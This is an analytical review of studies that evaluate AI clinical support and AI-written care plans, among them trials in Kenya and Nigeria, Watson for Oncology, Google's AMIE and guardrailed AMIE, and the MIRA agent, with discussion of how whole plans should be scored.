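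At first, a software error made physicians always see the original plan before the revised one, and they tended to judge the first plan they read more harshly. Abaluck and colleagues therefore analysed the physicians' ratings from only the 491 visits after they fixed the error, but used all 660 visits for more objective comparisons.

Health workers changed the prescriptions for 54% of patients, the diagnoses for 41% and the tests for 33%. They said the AI had helped them provide better care in 95% of visits. But the physicians found at least one error in 64% of the original plans, and this share was only about one percentage point lower after the AI's comments, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Slightly fewer plans lacked a needed medicine, although the number of tests the physicians considered useless rose from 8 to about 10 per 100 patients.

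Three academic physicians also reviewed plans for 59 patients, with two of them rating each plan. They had not met the patients, but they could read the treating physician's notes and the test results. They were considerably more positive:

| Rating of the same 59 patients' plans | Academic physicians | On-site physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Original plans with any error | 63% | 93% |
| Change after AI comments | down 15.8 points | down 3.6 points |
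| Original plans with a risk of long-term harm | 20% | 47% |
| Change after AI comments | down 8.4 points | down 6.5 points |

Neither change in the on-site physicians' ratings was statistically significant. Still, the two groups' estimates for long-term harm are quite close, and with only 59 patients the size of the gap between them is uncertain. These patients also don't represent the clinics' patients as a whole, because Abaluck and colleagues chose cases where the on-site physicians saw a lot of harm in the original plan or a large difference between the two plans.

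Laboratory tests provided a check that didn't depend on anyone's opinion of the plans. The researchers offered extra tests for malaria, urinary infection and anaemia to patients with relevant symptoms. This table shows how many patients with each condition the different plans would have tested, and how many without it. (The second group includes patients with no relevant symptoms, whom the researchers assumed not to have the condition.)

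| Condition | Health worker before AI | Health worker after AI | On-site physician |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaria (15 patients had it) | 13 with, 300 without | 12 with, 278 without | 9 with, 129 without |
| Urinary infection (15 had it) | 2 with, 25 without | 3 with, 38 without | 3 with, 11 without |
| Anaemia (49 had it) | 4 with, 37 without | 5 with, 60 without | 4 with, 16 without |

The AI prompted more tests for anaemia and urinary infection, but almost all the extra tests were for patients without the condition. These tests are cheap (a urine test costs about 50 cents), so finding a few more cases might still justify them. For malaria, the AI reduced unnecessary testing, but one case was missed because of a human mistake. The model had advised the health worker to make sure the malaria test was positive before giving treatment, but the health worker removed the test and kept the drug.

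The table also shows that the on-site physicians were an imperfect standard. They would have tested only four of the 49 patients with anaemia, and fewer of the malaria cases than the health workers.

### Which advice the health workers followed

The model made an average of 3.75 recommendations per patient that would have changed the plan or the record. Abaluck and colleagues used GPT-5 to compare each one with the physician's notes. Following the advice would have brought the health worker's plan or record closer to the physician's notes in 53% of cases and moved it further away in 35%. The effect was unclear in the remaining 12%.

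Health workers followed about a third of the recommendations, and overall they were barely better than chance at choosing the helpful ones. From the averages that Abaluck and colleagues report, one can work out how often they accepted each kind:

| Subject of the recommendation | Accepted if it moved closer to the physician | Accepted if it moved further away |
|---|---|---|
| Prescriptions | 52% | 35% |
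| Laboratory tests | 48% | 45% |
| Advice to the patient | 34% | 11% |
| History and examination | 24% | 23% |
| All recommendations | 37% | 34% |

The overall row understates how well health workers judged the recommendations. Many of the helpful recommendations were about the history and examination, and health workers rarely acted on these, which lowered their overall acceptance of helpful advice. They were noticeably better at judging recommendations about prescriptions and advice to patients. They showed almost no ability to tell good suggestions about tests from bad ones, which fits the laboratory results.

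Even the better choices about prescriptions made little difference. Accepted good suggestions minus accepted bad ones came to a net gain of about 0.1 prescription changes per patient, while the original plans differed from the physician's by about 2.7 prescriptions per patient.

The health workers in Nigeria had little at stake, because they knew that a physician would see every patient and that nobody would act on their plans. They also saw patients outside their usual work, and said they would normally have referred 77% of them to a physician. In Kenya, the officers' decisions were real, and the software graded its comments by severity. Yet clinicians in both countries often did not follow good advice, so the artificial setting in Nigeria is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

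### Why a plan can look better without helping the patient

Neither the model nor a reviewer who reads only the notes can account for what the clinician failed to find out. If a doctor never asks a man with pneumonia what medicines he takes, the notes won't show that he takes warfarin. The model might improve the antibiotic dose and add a follow-up visit, and a reviewer would prefer the new plan, but the patient would still be at risk of bleeding from taking the antibiotic with warfarin.

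Suppose 100 plans contain 60 errors, of which 40 come from missing information and 20 from poor reasoning about what the clinician wrote down. If the AI corrects five of the reasoning errors, someone who reads only the notes sees errors fall by a quarter, from 20 to 15, while someone who has examined the patients sees them fall by about 8%, from 60 to 55.

This explanation fits Kenya better than Kano, where the academic reviewers also had the treating physician's notes. Abaluck and colleagues tested it by giving the model the physician's record of symptoms and findings along with the health worker's plan. The model's advice about tests improved, but it still made more than one recommendation per patient that moved away from the physician's plan, so missing information was only part of the problem.

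In Kano, much of the disagreement between the academic and on-site physicians seems to have been about high blood pressure. The AI prompted health workers to do more about it, which the academic physicians valued more. They had more training and may have been right, since untreated high blood pressure can cause strokes years later. The on-site physicians may have doubted that a patient who had come about something else would keep taking blood pressure tablets.

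The model's instructions were to treat high blood pressure as a low priority unless there were signs of severe heart disease. Yet the sample of advice that Abaluck and colleagues published, for a patient with a joint problem, began with rechecking her blood pressure and starting or adjusting treatment if it stayed high. The model seems to have strayed from its instructions, though quite possibly in a useful way, since her reading was 163/107 and the painkiller in the health worker's plan can raise blood pressure. The example also shows how hard it is to limit a model that comments on whole plans, because a problem outside its instructions may affect the treatment they cover.

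Better plans may also have little effect on short-term outcomes because many patients in primary care recover anyway. Alastair Denniston, a co-author of the Kenyan trial, makes this point in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. The benefits of treating diabetes or high blood pressure properly may take years to appear, so a 14-day follow-up would miss them.

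Patients' behaviour can also be a misleading measure of care. In Korom and colleagues' study, patients who received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere than those who received only appropriate ones, by 7.9% to 12.3%. Some patients may have gone elsewhere because the officer refused them an antibiotic they wanted but didn't need. Counting further visits as a bad outcome could then make good prescribing look like failure.

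### Older models and newer evidence

The models in these studies are now old. The Kenyan trial used a May 2025 release of GPT-4o, which Korom and colleagues note Penda chose partly because it responded quickly. The Kano study ran from January to May 2025. Newer models would probably give better advice, but they still couldn't use unrecorded information or make a busy clinician read a comment. Both studies took place in private urban clinics. Penda already audited its clinicians' work, so such a tool could help more in clinics with less supervision, if they have the staff and software to support it.

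A later study suggests that doctors gain most outside their usual field. In *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026), nine primary care physicians wrote plans and then revised them after seeing AI recommendations. On specialist cases, their revised plans included 60.4% of guideline recommendations, up from 30.2%, and the physicians added few inappropriate items. This is again an improvement in written plans, which can follow every guideline and still be too costly or impractical for the patient.

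Doctors may also filter advice better than the health workers in Kano did. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) tested 46 physicians on clinical questions. They switched to the AI's answer 64.3% of the time when it was right and their first answer was wrong, and kept their own answer 64.6% of the time when they were right and the AI was wrong. The questions had known correct answers, so this was an easier test of judgment than reviewing a real patient's care plan.

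Citations made the physicians more willing to accept advice, whether or not it was correct. They adopted correct advice 77% of the time when it came with a source they thought supported it, and 34% of the time otherwise. But they resisted wrong advice only 35% of the time with such a source, compared with 92% without one. The physicians judged for themselves whether a source supported the advice, so those already inclined to agree may have been more likely to decide that it did. Adding references to AI Consult's comments might still reduce the under-reliance seen in Kenya, but it might also make clinicians less likely to reject its harmful suggestions.

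## AMIE and MIRA, systems that write the whole plan

In the 2010s, before language models could write care plans, IBM sold Watson for Oncology, software that proposed cancer treatments. IBM trained it with doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York. Given a patient's details, it sorted possible treatments into "recommended", "for consideration" and "not recommended". Hospitals mostly tested it by counting how often it agreed with their own doctors. At a hospital in Bengaluru, India, Somashekhar and colleagues (2018) found agreement in 93% of 638 breast cancers, counting treatments rated "for consideration" as matches. Agreement is a weak measure because software that always agrees with the doctor changes nothing for the patient, and a disagreement doesn't show who was right. In 2018 the news site STAT reported that internal IBM documents described unsafe recommendations,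 including one to give a hypothetical patient with severe bleeding a drug that can cause bleeding. IBM later discontinued the product, and in 2022 it sold much of its health business to an investment firm.

### Planning with help from GPT-4

In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, Goh and colleagues (2025) scored physicians' plans against lists of good answers that experts had agreed in advance. They randomised 92 physicians to work through five cases with or without GPT-4. Both groups could also use ordinary references such as UpToDate and Google. The cases came from real patients, and the researchers revealed information in stages, so the physicians had to revise their plans as they went.

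| | Physicians with GPT-4 | Physicians without it | GPT-4 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 43.0% | 35.7% | 43.7% |
| Average time per case | 13.4 minutes | 11.5 minutes | not given |

Physicians with GPT-4 scored higher than the other group, with an adjusted difference of 6.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 10.2), and took about two minutes longer per case. Longer answers tended to score higher, and adjusting for length reduced the difference to 3.7 points.

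GPT-4 alone did about as well as physicians using it, but this doesn't show that the physicians added nothing. The figure for GPT-4 alone rests on 25 answers, five for each case, and the confidence interval includes differences of at least seven points in either direction.

The marking scheme awarded points for good answers but deducted none for bad ones, so Goh and colleagues also rated the potential for harm. They found that 7.7% of answers written with GPT-4 and 7.5% of those written without it could have caused severe harm. GPT-4 helped the physicians include more of what the experts wanted, but it didn't noticeably reduce the share of dangerous answers.

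### How AMIE builds a plan

In that trial, GPT-4 worked from cases that the researchers had already written up. AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer), a Google research system, interviews the patient itself and then writes the plan. Earlier versions concentrated on diagnosis, but the version in *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* (Liévin, Palepu and colleagues, 2026) follows a patient over several visits.

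Google splits the work between two agents, which are language-model programs with separate tasks. A dialogue agent chats with the patient and has to reply quickly. A planning agent works more slowly in the background. According to the paper's supplement, the planning agent goes through these steps:

1. It turns the case into search queries and retrieves relevant clinical guidelines, up to 256,000 tokens (pieces of words), which is several hundred pages.
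2. While the search runs, it writes four draft plans without seeing the guidelines. This saves time and produces a wider range of ideas.
3. It merges the drafts into one plan with the full text of the guidelines in front of it, and adds citations.

The whole process takes about 80 seconds. The guidelines come from Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) and BMJ Best Practice. The system can also consult drug formularies, which list doses, side effects and interactions.

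The dialogue agent uses the latest plan to decide what to ask next. One referee worried that the plan would fall behind the conversation. The researchers replied in the peer review file that it can lag by a few turns, which they accept for speed. They added that the dialogue agent always has access to the whole conversation. Once the chat ends, AMIE writes a final plan from the complete transcript.

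Each plan has three lists: things to ask or measure during the visit, tests to order, and treatments or other recommendations. The supplement gives an example for a fictional patient with an undiagnosed phaeochromocytoma, a rare tumour that releases hormones and raises blood pressure. The plan includes the right hormone tests, a heart tracing and a follow-up visit in one to two weeks. Its 14 items are sensible and most have citations, which makes its gaps hard to see. A referee noticed that it didn't mention genetic testing or address whether the patient's blood pressure was already an emergency. The published supplement acknowledges both gaps.

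### AMIE against 21 primary care doctors

Liévin and colleagues compared AMIE with 21 primary care doctors from Canada and India on 100 invented cases. Patient actors played each case over three visits by text chat. Specialists then rated the plans without knowing who had written them.

AMIE was non-inferior overall, meaning that it was not worse by more than a set margin. Topol reports these ratings for the third visit:

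| Specialists' favourable ratings | AMIE | Doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Management plan overall | 98% | 81% |
| Preciseness of treatment | 95% | 67% |
| Alignment with guidelines | 100% | 86% |

The specialists also used a new rubric for management reasoning. According to *From diagnosis to treatment* (Liévin and Palepu, 2025), it covers respect for the patient's preferences and constraints, shared decision-making, the choice between options, monitoring and adjustment of the plan, and the likely course of the illness. These are sensible criteria, and a simple count of correct drugs and tests would miss most of them. But the researchers call the rubric a pilot, and a referee objected that nobody outside the project had validated it.

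The comparison favoured AMIE in some ways. The researchers designed the cases around the British guidelines that AMIE retrieves, and the specialists rated how well plans followed them. The doctors could consult the same guidelines, but they don't practise in Britain. In one case, a doctor who was asked what other plans would be acceptable pointed to Canadian guidelines. Julie Jacko, a professor of health informatics at Edinburgh, notes in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to presentation of two new medical AI models* that many of AMIE's gains were in the precision and completeness of its plans, with fewer clear differences in clinical correctness.

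The two cases in *Detailed view of two sample scenarios* show what such ratings can hide. In one, a 53-year-old woman had painful, swollen finger and toe joints. After the first visit, AMIE recommended an urgent referral to a joint specialist, blood tests, X-rays, advice on using ibuprofen safely, and exercise. The doctor's plan was much shorter but included kidney and liver tests that AMIE left out. These would be useful because ibuprofen can harm the kidneys and a common drug for rheumatoid arthritis can harm the liver. The woman had also smoked for 30 years, a risk factor for the disease, but neither AMIE nor the doctor asked about smoking at that visit, so neither plan advised her to stop.

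A referee thought this doctor had reached a conclusion without asking enough questions, and that other physicians had also found the case concerning. If some of the 21 doctors worked less carefully by text chat than they would in a clinic, AMIE's results would look better than they should.

In the other case, of coeliac disease, AMIE proposed a stool test for fat. Reviewers could not find this test in the guidelines the plan cited, and it may not be routine practice. A doctor can therefore see from a plan's citations which documents AMIE consulted, but she has to open them to check whether they support the plan. In the joint pain case, reviewers also found items that went beyond the guidelines but seemed reasonable. Such departures aren't necessarily mistakes, and Topol worries more that AMIE sticks too closely to guidelines written for typical patients.

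The study also tested knowledge of drugs with 600 multiple-choice questions. On the harder ones, AMIE scored 58% and the doctors 48%, even when the doctors could look things up. The version of Google's Gemini that AMIE runs on also wrote the questions, which pharmacists then refined. A referee asked whether this gave AMIE an advantage. Wei Xing, a statistician quoted by the Science Media Centre, says general-purpose models did about as well as AMIE on one of the paper's benchmarks. AMIE's medical design may therefore matter less than the general progress of language models.

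Google has not released the model, so outsiders can't easily check it. Google gave access to one referee, who found the model slow and thought its long lists of questions resembled a medical student's.

### MIRA's work inside a copy of a health record

MIRA (Medical Intelligence for Reasoning and Action) both writes advice and places orders in a health record. Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues built it on GPT-4o and ran it in a sandbox, a test copy of a hospital record system that cannot affect real patients (*Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents*, 2026).

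Ferber and colleagues took 574 real emergency cases from MIMIC-IV, a public database of records from an American teaching hospital. Each patient had one of eight conditions, such as appendicitis, pneumonia or a pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lung). A second language model played the patient and answered from the documented history.

MIRA starts by questioning this simulated patient. It then requests examination findings, blood tests, cultures and scans, and revises its plan as results arrive. It can prescribe drugs with a dose, route and frequency, search for and order operations, and finally admit the patient with a diagnosis. The sandbox returns the earliest recorded result for each test, or no result if the real doctors never ordered it.

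That last rule makes the simulation easier to run, but it may leak information, because a result exists only if someone at the hospital thought the test worth doing. The physicians in the comparison got the same hints, so this doesn't obviously favour MIRA, but it could make both MIRA and the physicians look better than they would at a real bedside.

Ferber and colleagues gave MIRA eleven tools and a fixed menu of more than 85,000 possible actions. One referee liked the menu because a model that can only pick from a list is less likely to invent an order. But the menu includes pancreas transplants and major artery surgery, so it restricts the form of MIRA's orders much more than the range of decisions it can make.

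### MIRA's diagnoses and tests

Four board-certified physicians worked through 311 of the cases under the same conditions. MIRA's diagnosis was right in 87.8% and theirs in 78.1%. Combining those rates with the paired counts in the paper's supplement gives this breakdown:

| | Physician right | Physician wrong |
|---|---|---|
| MIRA right | 225 cases | 48 cases |
| MIRA wrong | 18 cases | 20 cases |

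The bottom row matters most for oversight. Of the 38 cases that MIRA got wrong, a physician working independently got only 18 right. Jakob Kather, who led the team, compares such systems to an aircraft's autopilot in TU Dresden's *AI agent MIRA supports clinical workflows in electronic health records* (2026) and says that ultimate responsibility will stay with physicians. A physician reviewing MIRA's diagnoses might catch more than 18 of the errors, because checking an answer can prompt ideas she would not have had alone, or she might catch fewer, since physicians in the Pakistani trial did worse when they saw wrong advice.

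A reviewer who could always tell whether MIRA or the physician was right would reach 94% accuracy (291 of 311). A physician who always replaced MIRA's answer with her own would reach only 78%. The gain from review therefore depends on knowing when to disagree with MIRA, which neither MIRA's accuracy nor the physicians' accuracy measures.

Xing argues that conditions with clear test results, such as appendicitis and pancreatitis, drove most of MIRA's lead, and that the gap was smallest for pneumonia and urinary infections. The published counts do not support this in the comparison with board-certified physicians. Of MIRA's net lead of 30 cases, appendicitis and pancreatitis together accounted for 12, and pneumonia and urinary infections together accounted for another 12.

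Xing's other criticism, that MIRA had more information to work with, is stronger. MIRA ordered 51% of the blood tests in the original records, while the physicians ordered 28%. Ferber and colleagues reply that extra blood tests are cheap and do little harm, and that MIRA still ordered only about half of those in the records. MIRA ordered fewer scans that the original doctors had not used than the physicians did, but it missed more of the scans the original doctors had used. In 46 cases only the physician selected the recorded imaging correctly, compared with 22 in which only MIRA did.

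### MIRA's treatment orders and errors

Ferber and colleagues checked treatment against guidelines, asking for instance whether a patient with an infected gallbladder received antibiotics. MIRA met 81% of these standards and the board-certified physicians met 50%. The gap looks very different once painkillers are separated out, which the supplement's counts make possible:

| Treatment standard | MIRA | Physicians |
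|---|---|---|
| Painkillers (187 checks) | 86% | 33% |
| Everything else (308 checks) | 79% | 60% |
| All (495 checks) | 81% | 50% |

Painkillers account for almost two-thirds of MIRA's net advantage. Experienced physicians seem unlikely to leave two-thirds of such patients without pain relief in real practice, but the simulation had no patients visibly in pain and no nurses asking for prescriptions. MIRA and the physicians were closer on treatments that are harder to forget. MIRA ordered blood thinners for 97% of patients with a lung clot and the physicians did so for 87%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

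The results for patients' existing medicines have a similar problem. MIRA wrote out a full list, while physicians often wrote "continue home medications", which Ferber and colleagues at first gave no credit. After a referee objected in the peer review file, they counted the phrase as a full match. MIRA still recorded 95% of the medicines, compared with 12.5% for the board-certified physicians. The researchers don't treat the gap as proof of better judgment, since emergency doctors often leave the list for a pharmacist or ward team to complete.

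Even so, this is probably where MIRA could help soonest. An AI that asks about every medicine could alert the doctor that the hypothetical pneumonia patient takes warfarin, and the doctor could then choose the antibiotic herself.

MIRA's drug orders were mostly sound. Topol reports that a physician reviewed 468 of them and judged 99.8% correct in indication and safety. But the physician also marked the route as wrong or unclear in 15 orders and the dose size in 11. In another check, 4.6% of all the medicines MIRA ordered were duplicates, compared with 6.8% and 0.7% for the two groups of physicians in the study.

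A few of the errors would be easy to miss. MIRA correctly started a patient with a lung clot on both warfarin and enoxaparin, an injected blood thinner that protects the patient until warfarin takes effect. But its plan left out the instruction to stop the injections after five to seven days. A ward doctor would normally deal with this, but if everyone assumed the plan was complete, the patient could receive two blood thinners for too long.

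All the original patients had been ill enough to be admitted to hospital, so Ferber and colleagues created 80 further cases to test whether MIRA could send patients home. It admitted all 38 patients who needed a bed and 9 of the 42 who did not. These errors are cautious, but in a crowded hospital an unnecessary admission takes a bed from another patient.

The researchers also altered the patient's language, mood or attitude in 80 cases. MIRA's accuracy fell in all six versions of the test, from 94% to between 84% and 92%, although Topol writes that the changes did not affect its performance. None of the drops was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, so they justify a larger study but are not yet evidence of a serious weakness.

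### What the referees changed

The first version of the MIRA paper compared the system with six physicians, four of whom were still in training. Referees called this group unrepresentative, so Ferber and colleagues recruited the four board-certified physicians. MIRA's lead over them was smaller than its lead over the original group, but still clear. Four physicians are still a small sample of the profession, even when they see hundreds of cases.

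Another objection was that the simulated patient gave too clear a history. The researchers had built its answers from hospital records written after the diagnosis was known, whereas a real patient might ramble, forget things or mention the important symptom last. Ferber and colleagues checked 933 conversations and found none in which the patient revealed the diagnosis. That rules out the most obvious kind of leak but doesn't show that the patient's story was as muddled as a real one, and one referee accepted that only a study with real patients could settle this.

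MIRA may also have been tested on cases that were in GPT-4o's training data. The cases come from MIMIC-IV, which is public, and OpenAI doesn't disclose what it used to train GPT-4o. The researchers agreed to acknowledge this possibility. If some test cases were in the training data, the results are closer to an upper limit than to what a new hospital should expect.

Both systems run on models that were already old when the papers appeared in June 2026, so current versions would probably do better. But newer models won't fix the problems with the comparisons. A better model could score higher on the same checks for painkillers, but that score still wouldn't show how well it plans care.

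### AMIE with real patients

In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) tested a different version of AMIE at a primary care clinic in Boston. One hundred patients chatted with it up to five days before an urgent-care appointment. Each patient's clinician received the transcript, a summary and a list of possible diagnoses.

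AMIE also wrote a care plan for each patient, but neither the patient nor the clinician saw it. Three evaluators later compared these plans with the clinicians' own, without knowing which was which. They found no significant difference in appropriateness (p = 0.1) or safety (p = 1.0), but they found the clinicians' plans more practical (p = 0.003) and more cost-effective (p = 0.004).

The clinicians had some advantages over AMIE, which had only the chat. They could examine the patient, they had AMIE's notes as well as their own, and they knew what their clinic could arrange. A lack of significant differences in a study of 100 patients also doesn't prove that the plans were equally safe, because rare dangerous plans might not appear in a study that small.

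Still, simulated cases are likely to miss practicality, because an actor never has to pay for a scan or take a morning off work to get one. Xing criticises the disease-management paper for returning to simulation without addressing this result. The paper's supplement mentions the Boston study, but reports only that the plans were similar in appropriateness and safety, and leaves out the two measures on which the clinicians did better.

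The safety arrangements were also much stricter than any clinic could maintain. A physician watched every chat live, ready to stop it if the patient seemed at risk, and then spoke with the patient to correct any errors. No physician had to stop a chat. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis for 90% of patients. These results justify larger trials, but they come from patients who spoke English, used a computer, had a single main complaint and did not need emergency care. The study also excluded pregnancy and mental health problems.

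### Care managers who knew the patients

In *Can AI write my care plans?*, by Oras, Puis and colleagues (2026), ChatGPT-5 wrote plans for 11 people using the same records and assessments as their care managers, who coordinate services for people with long-term illnesses. The care managers assessed the plans for their own patients, whereas the evaluators in Boston worked from records and transcripts.

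The managers considered nine of the plans safe or minimally risky. In the other two, they found medication problems that could have harmed the patient if uncorrected. Only four plans added something useful, such as a newly noted allergy or clearer follow-up, while five added little and two contained wrong or confusing details.

Some errors show why knowing the patient helps. One plan listed a diagnosis that belonged to the patient's spouse. Others included treatments that had already ended. A reviewer who didn't know the patient could find every item medically sensible and approve the plan. The managers noticed the errors because they knew the household and what had changed since the last discharge letter.

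With only eleven hand-picked patients, the study can't establish how common these errors are. Knowing that AI had written the plans could also have made the managers stricter or more curious than usual. But the study used a widely available chatbot and ordinary records, so it is closer than either *Nature* paper to how a busy care manager might use AI.

### How to score a whole plan

These studies judge plans in different ways, and the method can affect which plan scores higher. Suppose a good plan for a patient needs ten items. Plan A contains six of them and nothing else, while Plan B contains eight of them and also eight unnecessary tests and drugs.

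| | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Needed items included (recall) | 60% | 80% |
| Listed items that were needed (precision) | 100% | 50% |
| Score with one point off for each unneeded item | 6 | 0 |

Plan B scores better on recall but much worse on the other two measures. Language models tend to write long plans, so scoring by recall alone will usually overrate them. Goh and colleagues partly dealt with this by capping the points for each question. MIRA's referees asked for precision as well as recall, and precision varied by illness. In appendicitis, 88% of the procedures MIRA ordered matched the original record, compared with 74% for the board-certified physicians. In urinary infections, the figures were 20% and 8%.

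Scoring MIRA by how well it matches the hospital record has the same weakness as the old tests of Watson for Oncology. If the original doctors ordered a scan out of habit, MIRA loses credit for skipping it. Ferber and colleagues added guideline checks and a separate safety review partly because they recognise that more than one course of action can be right.

Guidelines don't settle the matter either. Goh and colleagues give the example of a 2 cm growth found by chance in a patient's lung. An immediate biopsy may be best for someone who is unlikely to return for follow-up, while repeated scans may suit someone with a short life expectancy. A marking scheme that accepts only one of these answers will penalise a doctor who chooses the other because it suits the patient.

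Using another language model as the judge is cheap, but such judges tend to favour machine-written text. When Liévin and colleagues were designing AMIE, they had a Gemini model compare AMIE's plans with reference plans, and it rated AMIE's better in 75% to 95% of comparisons on average. Aware of the bias, they used these scores to choose between designs and relied on human specialists for the main results. Ferber and colleagues used GPT-4o to grade much of MIRA's work. After a referee objected, they had a physician recheck samples, and found close agreement with GPT-4o's grades and no tendency for GPT-4o to favour MIRA.

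A fairer rubric would count omissions and harmful additions separately, as Wu and colleagues did with their 4,249 possible actions. It would also require someone who knows the patient and the clinic to judge whether the plan could be carried out. This would cost much more than scoring text, and the ratings could still be wrong, as the disagreement between physicians in Kano suggests.

### From a better plan to a healthier patient

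None of these studies measured whether patients did better because an AI had written their plan. A better plan helps only if the clinician adopts the improvement, the patient follows it, and it changes the course of the illness.

Suppose AI improves the plans of 300 patients in every 1,000, clinicians adopt half of the improvements, and half of those patients follow the new advice. If the change prevents a bad outcome for one in ten of the remaining 75, seven or eight patients in every 1,000 benefit. If 100 of the 1,000 would otherwise have had a bad outcome, a trial would need nearly 50,000 patients to detect the difference reliably. However, a reviewer comparing the written plans would see a large improvement after reading a few dozen.

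The numbers are invented, but the pattern resembles the Kenyan trial's results. An average can also hide harm. If the same AI left out a clotting test for one patient in 1,000, most evaluations of plan quality would not detect the omission.

Topol wants randomised trials that compare AI alone, clinicians alone and the two together, but expects that funding would be hard to find and that the models would change before such a trial finished. The AI-only group would be the hardest to justify ethically, since MIRA and AMIE have both left out things a patient might need. Google has tested a more cautious arrangement, in which AMIE interviews the patient and a physician approves the plan before the patient sees it. It has also begun a nationwide study of AI in virtual care (Schaekermann, 2026, *New research shows how AMIE, our medical AI, could help manage health conditions*).

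## Guardrailed AMIE, where a physician approves the plan before the patient sees it

AMIE can write a detailed care plan, but health systems generally require a licensed professional to take responsibility for what a patient hears about diagnosis and treatment. Google therefore built guardrailed AMIE, a version that interviews the patient and leaves all personal advice to a physician. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, call this asynchronous oversight, because the physician reviews the case later without having to follow the chat. By contrast, a physician watched every chat live in AMIE's Boston study, and a doctor has to rate each reply from Mo, a chatbot from the telehealth company Alan, within 15 minutes.

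### From the chat to the physician's decision

A case goes through five steps:

1. AMIE asks about symptoms, medical history, medicines and family until it has enough for a first list of possible diagnoses, or reaches a limit on the number of turns.
2. It asks narrower questions to test that list, without telling the patient what is on it.
3. It summarises what the patient said, invites corrections and questions, and explains that a physician will review the conversation.
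4. A separate program writes a medical note, including possible diagnoses and a plan, and then a draft message to the patient.
5. A physician edits the note and message as she sees fit. She then either sends the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

The note follows the four-part SOAP format: what the patient reports (subjective), measurements and test results (objective), the likely diagnoses (assessment) and the plan. AMIE writes the first two parts, then uses them to work out the diagnosis, so a mistake in either can affect the diagnosis. In one case the note left out the patient's pain in the upper right abdomen, and AMIE then rated an inflamed gallbladder as less likely.

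Ten outpatient physicians helped design the review screen, which Google calls the clinician cockpit. They wanted to see the whole conversation and edit any part of the note. The final version shows the transcript on the left, the note in the middle and the message on the right.

### Enforcing the ban on advice

The ban covers any diagnosis for this patient and any recommendation of treatment, tests, referrals or lifestyle changes. AMIE's instructions forbid such advice, but patients often press for answers, and a model trained to be helpful may provide them. A second program therefore checks every reply before the patient sees it and rewrites any that contain such advice, up to three times.

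To test this checker, three medical students labelled 1,309 turns from 100 older AMIE conversations. All three agreed on about 80% of them. The checker matched the final labels 96% of the time, but a conversation has about 13 turns. If errors were independent, the checker would misjudge at least one turn in about 41% of conversations. Some of those errors would be false alarms, though, and AMIE's own instructions already prevent most advice.

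Vedadi and colleagues then compared AMIE with human clinicians under the same ban, in a simulation of 60 cases. One independent physician rated each conversation for breaches:

| Conversations | AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Primary care physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated as keeping to the ban | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| Rated as definitely containing advice | 0% | 5% | 15% |

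AMIE's possible breaches were mild, such as suggesting that a patient keep a more detailed log of blood pressure readings. A primary care physician, by contrast, told a pregnant patient with epilepsy that it was important to adjust the dose and promised to order blood tests. Because only one rater judged each conversation and the definition of a breach was vague, the small difference between AMIE and the nurse practitioners and physician assistants is not meaningful.

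The ban can also delay advice a patient needs at once. In a published example, a fictional 47-year-old woman with stomach pain mentioned vomiting what looked like coffee grounds, a sign of bleeding. AMIE replied that this could be significant, but that a doctor would review her case and she would get instructions by email. The reviewing physician added a warning to go to hospital if the vomiting returned, which would help only if it reached her in time. In Boston, where physicians could speak to patients straight away, they made clarifying remarks in three of 100 chats. Brodeur and colleagues report that one was to rule out a possible emergency and another was to explain when to seek emergency care.

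### The comparison with clinicians

There were two human groups. One had 20 primary care physicians, most with no more than five years' experience. The other had 10 nurse practitioners and 10 physician assistants, who typically had more experience. An actor played each case three times by text chat, once with AMIE and once with a clinician from each group. The clinicians wrote their own notes and messages. Twenty more-experienced physicians then reviewed the drafts without being told who had written them, and 19 others rated the results.

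AMIE's lead was much larger on diagnosis than on planning. An automated grader scored its top diagnosis as correct in 81.7% of cases, compared with 63.3% for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants and 53.3% for the primary care physicians. But AMIE's plans covered only 38.5% of the steps in the answer key, compared with 33% to 34% for the human groups. A sensible plan needn't include every step in the key, but the physician raters also often found tests and treatments missing from all three groups' plans.

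The comparison is unfair to the clinicians, as Vedadi and colleagues acknowledge. The clinicians had no training in this way of working. Doctors learn to test possible diagnoses as they question a patient, and are used to telling the patient what they think, so the ban on doing so may have disrupted their reasoning as well as their conversation. Stutz and Harris (2025), in *Enabling physician-centered oversight for AMIE*, write that results from this workflow probably understate clinicians' abilities significantly. The study also had no group of physicians consulting in the normal way, so it can't show whether AMIE with a reviewer is better or worse than an ordinary appointment.

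### What the physicians' edits changed

The reviewers accepted 56 of AMIE's 60 messages, with or without edits, and asked for a follow-up consultation for the other four. They also accepted 56 messages from the nurse practitioners and physician assistants, and 48 from the primary care physicians.

The overseeing physicians saw a clinically significant reason to edit AMIE's plan in half of its cases, but the edits did little for the quality that independent raters measured. AMIE's diagnoses got better in 4 cases, got worse in 13 and stayed the same in 43. By comparison, edits improved the primary care physicians' diagnoses in 12 cases and the other clinicians' in 10. In AMIE's plans, edits tended to improve the advice on follow-up and to worsen the choice of tests.

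Some of this is to be expected. AMIE's diagnoses started out better, so they had less room to improve and could get worse by more. The reviewers also shortened AMIE's long notes, often removing the reasons for each possible diagnosis, and a rater might score a shorter note lower even if the patient would be no worse off. In interviews, reviewers said they had edited for other clinicians and billing as well as for the patient.

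The raters' overall verdicts are more informative about safety, because raters judged whether the reviewer had corrected any clinically significant error. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

| Verdict on the reviewed case | AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Primary care physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| No clinically significant error | 41 | 26 | 21 |
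| Significant error, which the reviewer corrected | 7 | 19 | 18 |
| Significant error left in, or a wrong decision by the reviewer | 12 | 15 | 21 |

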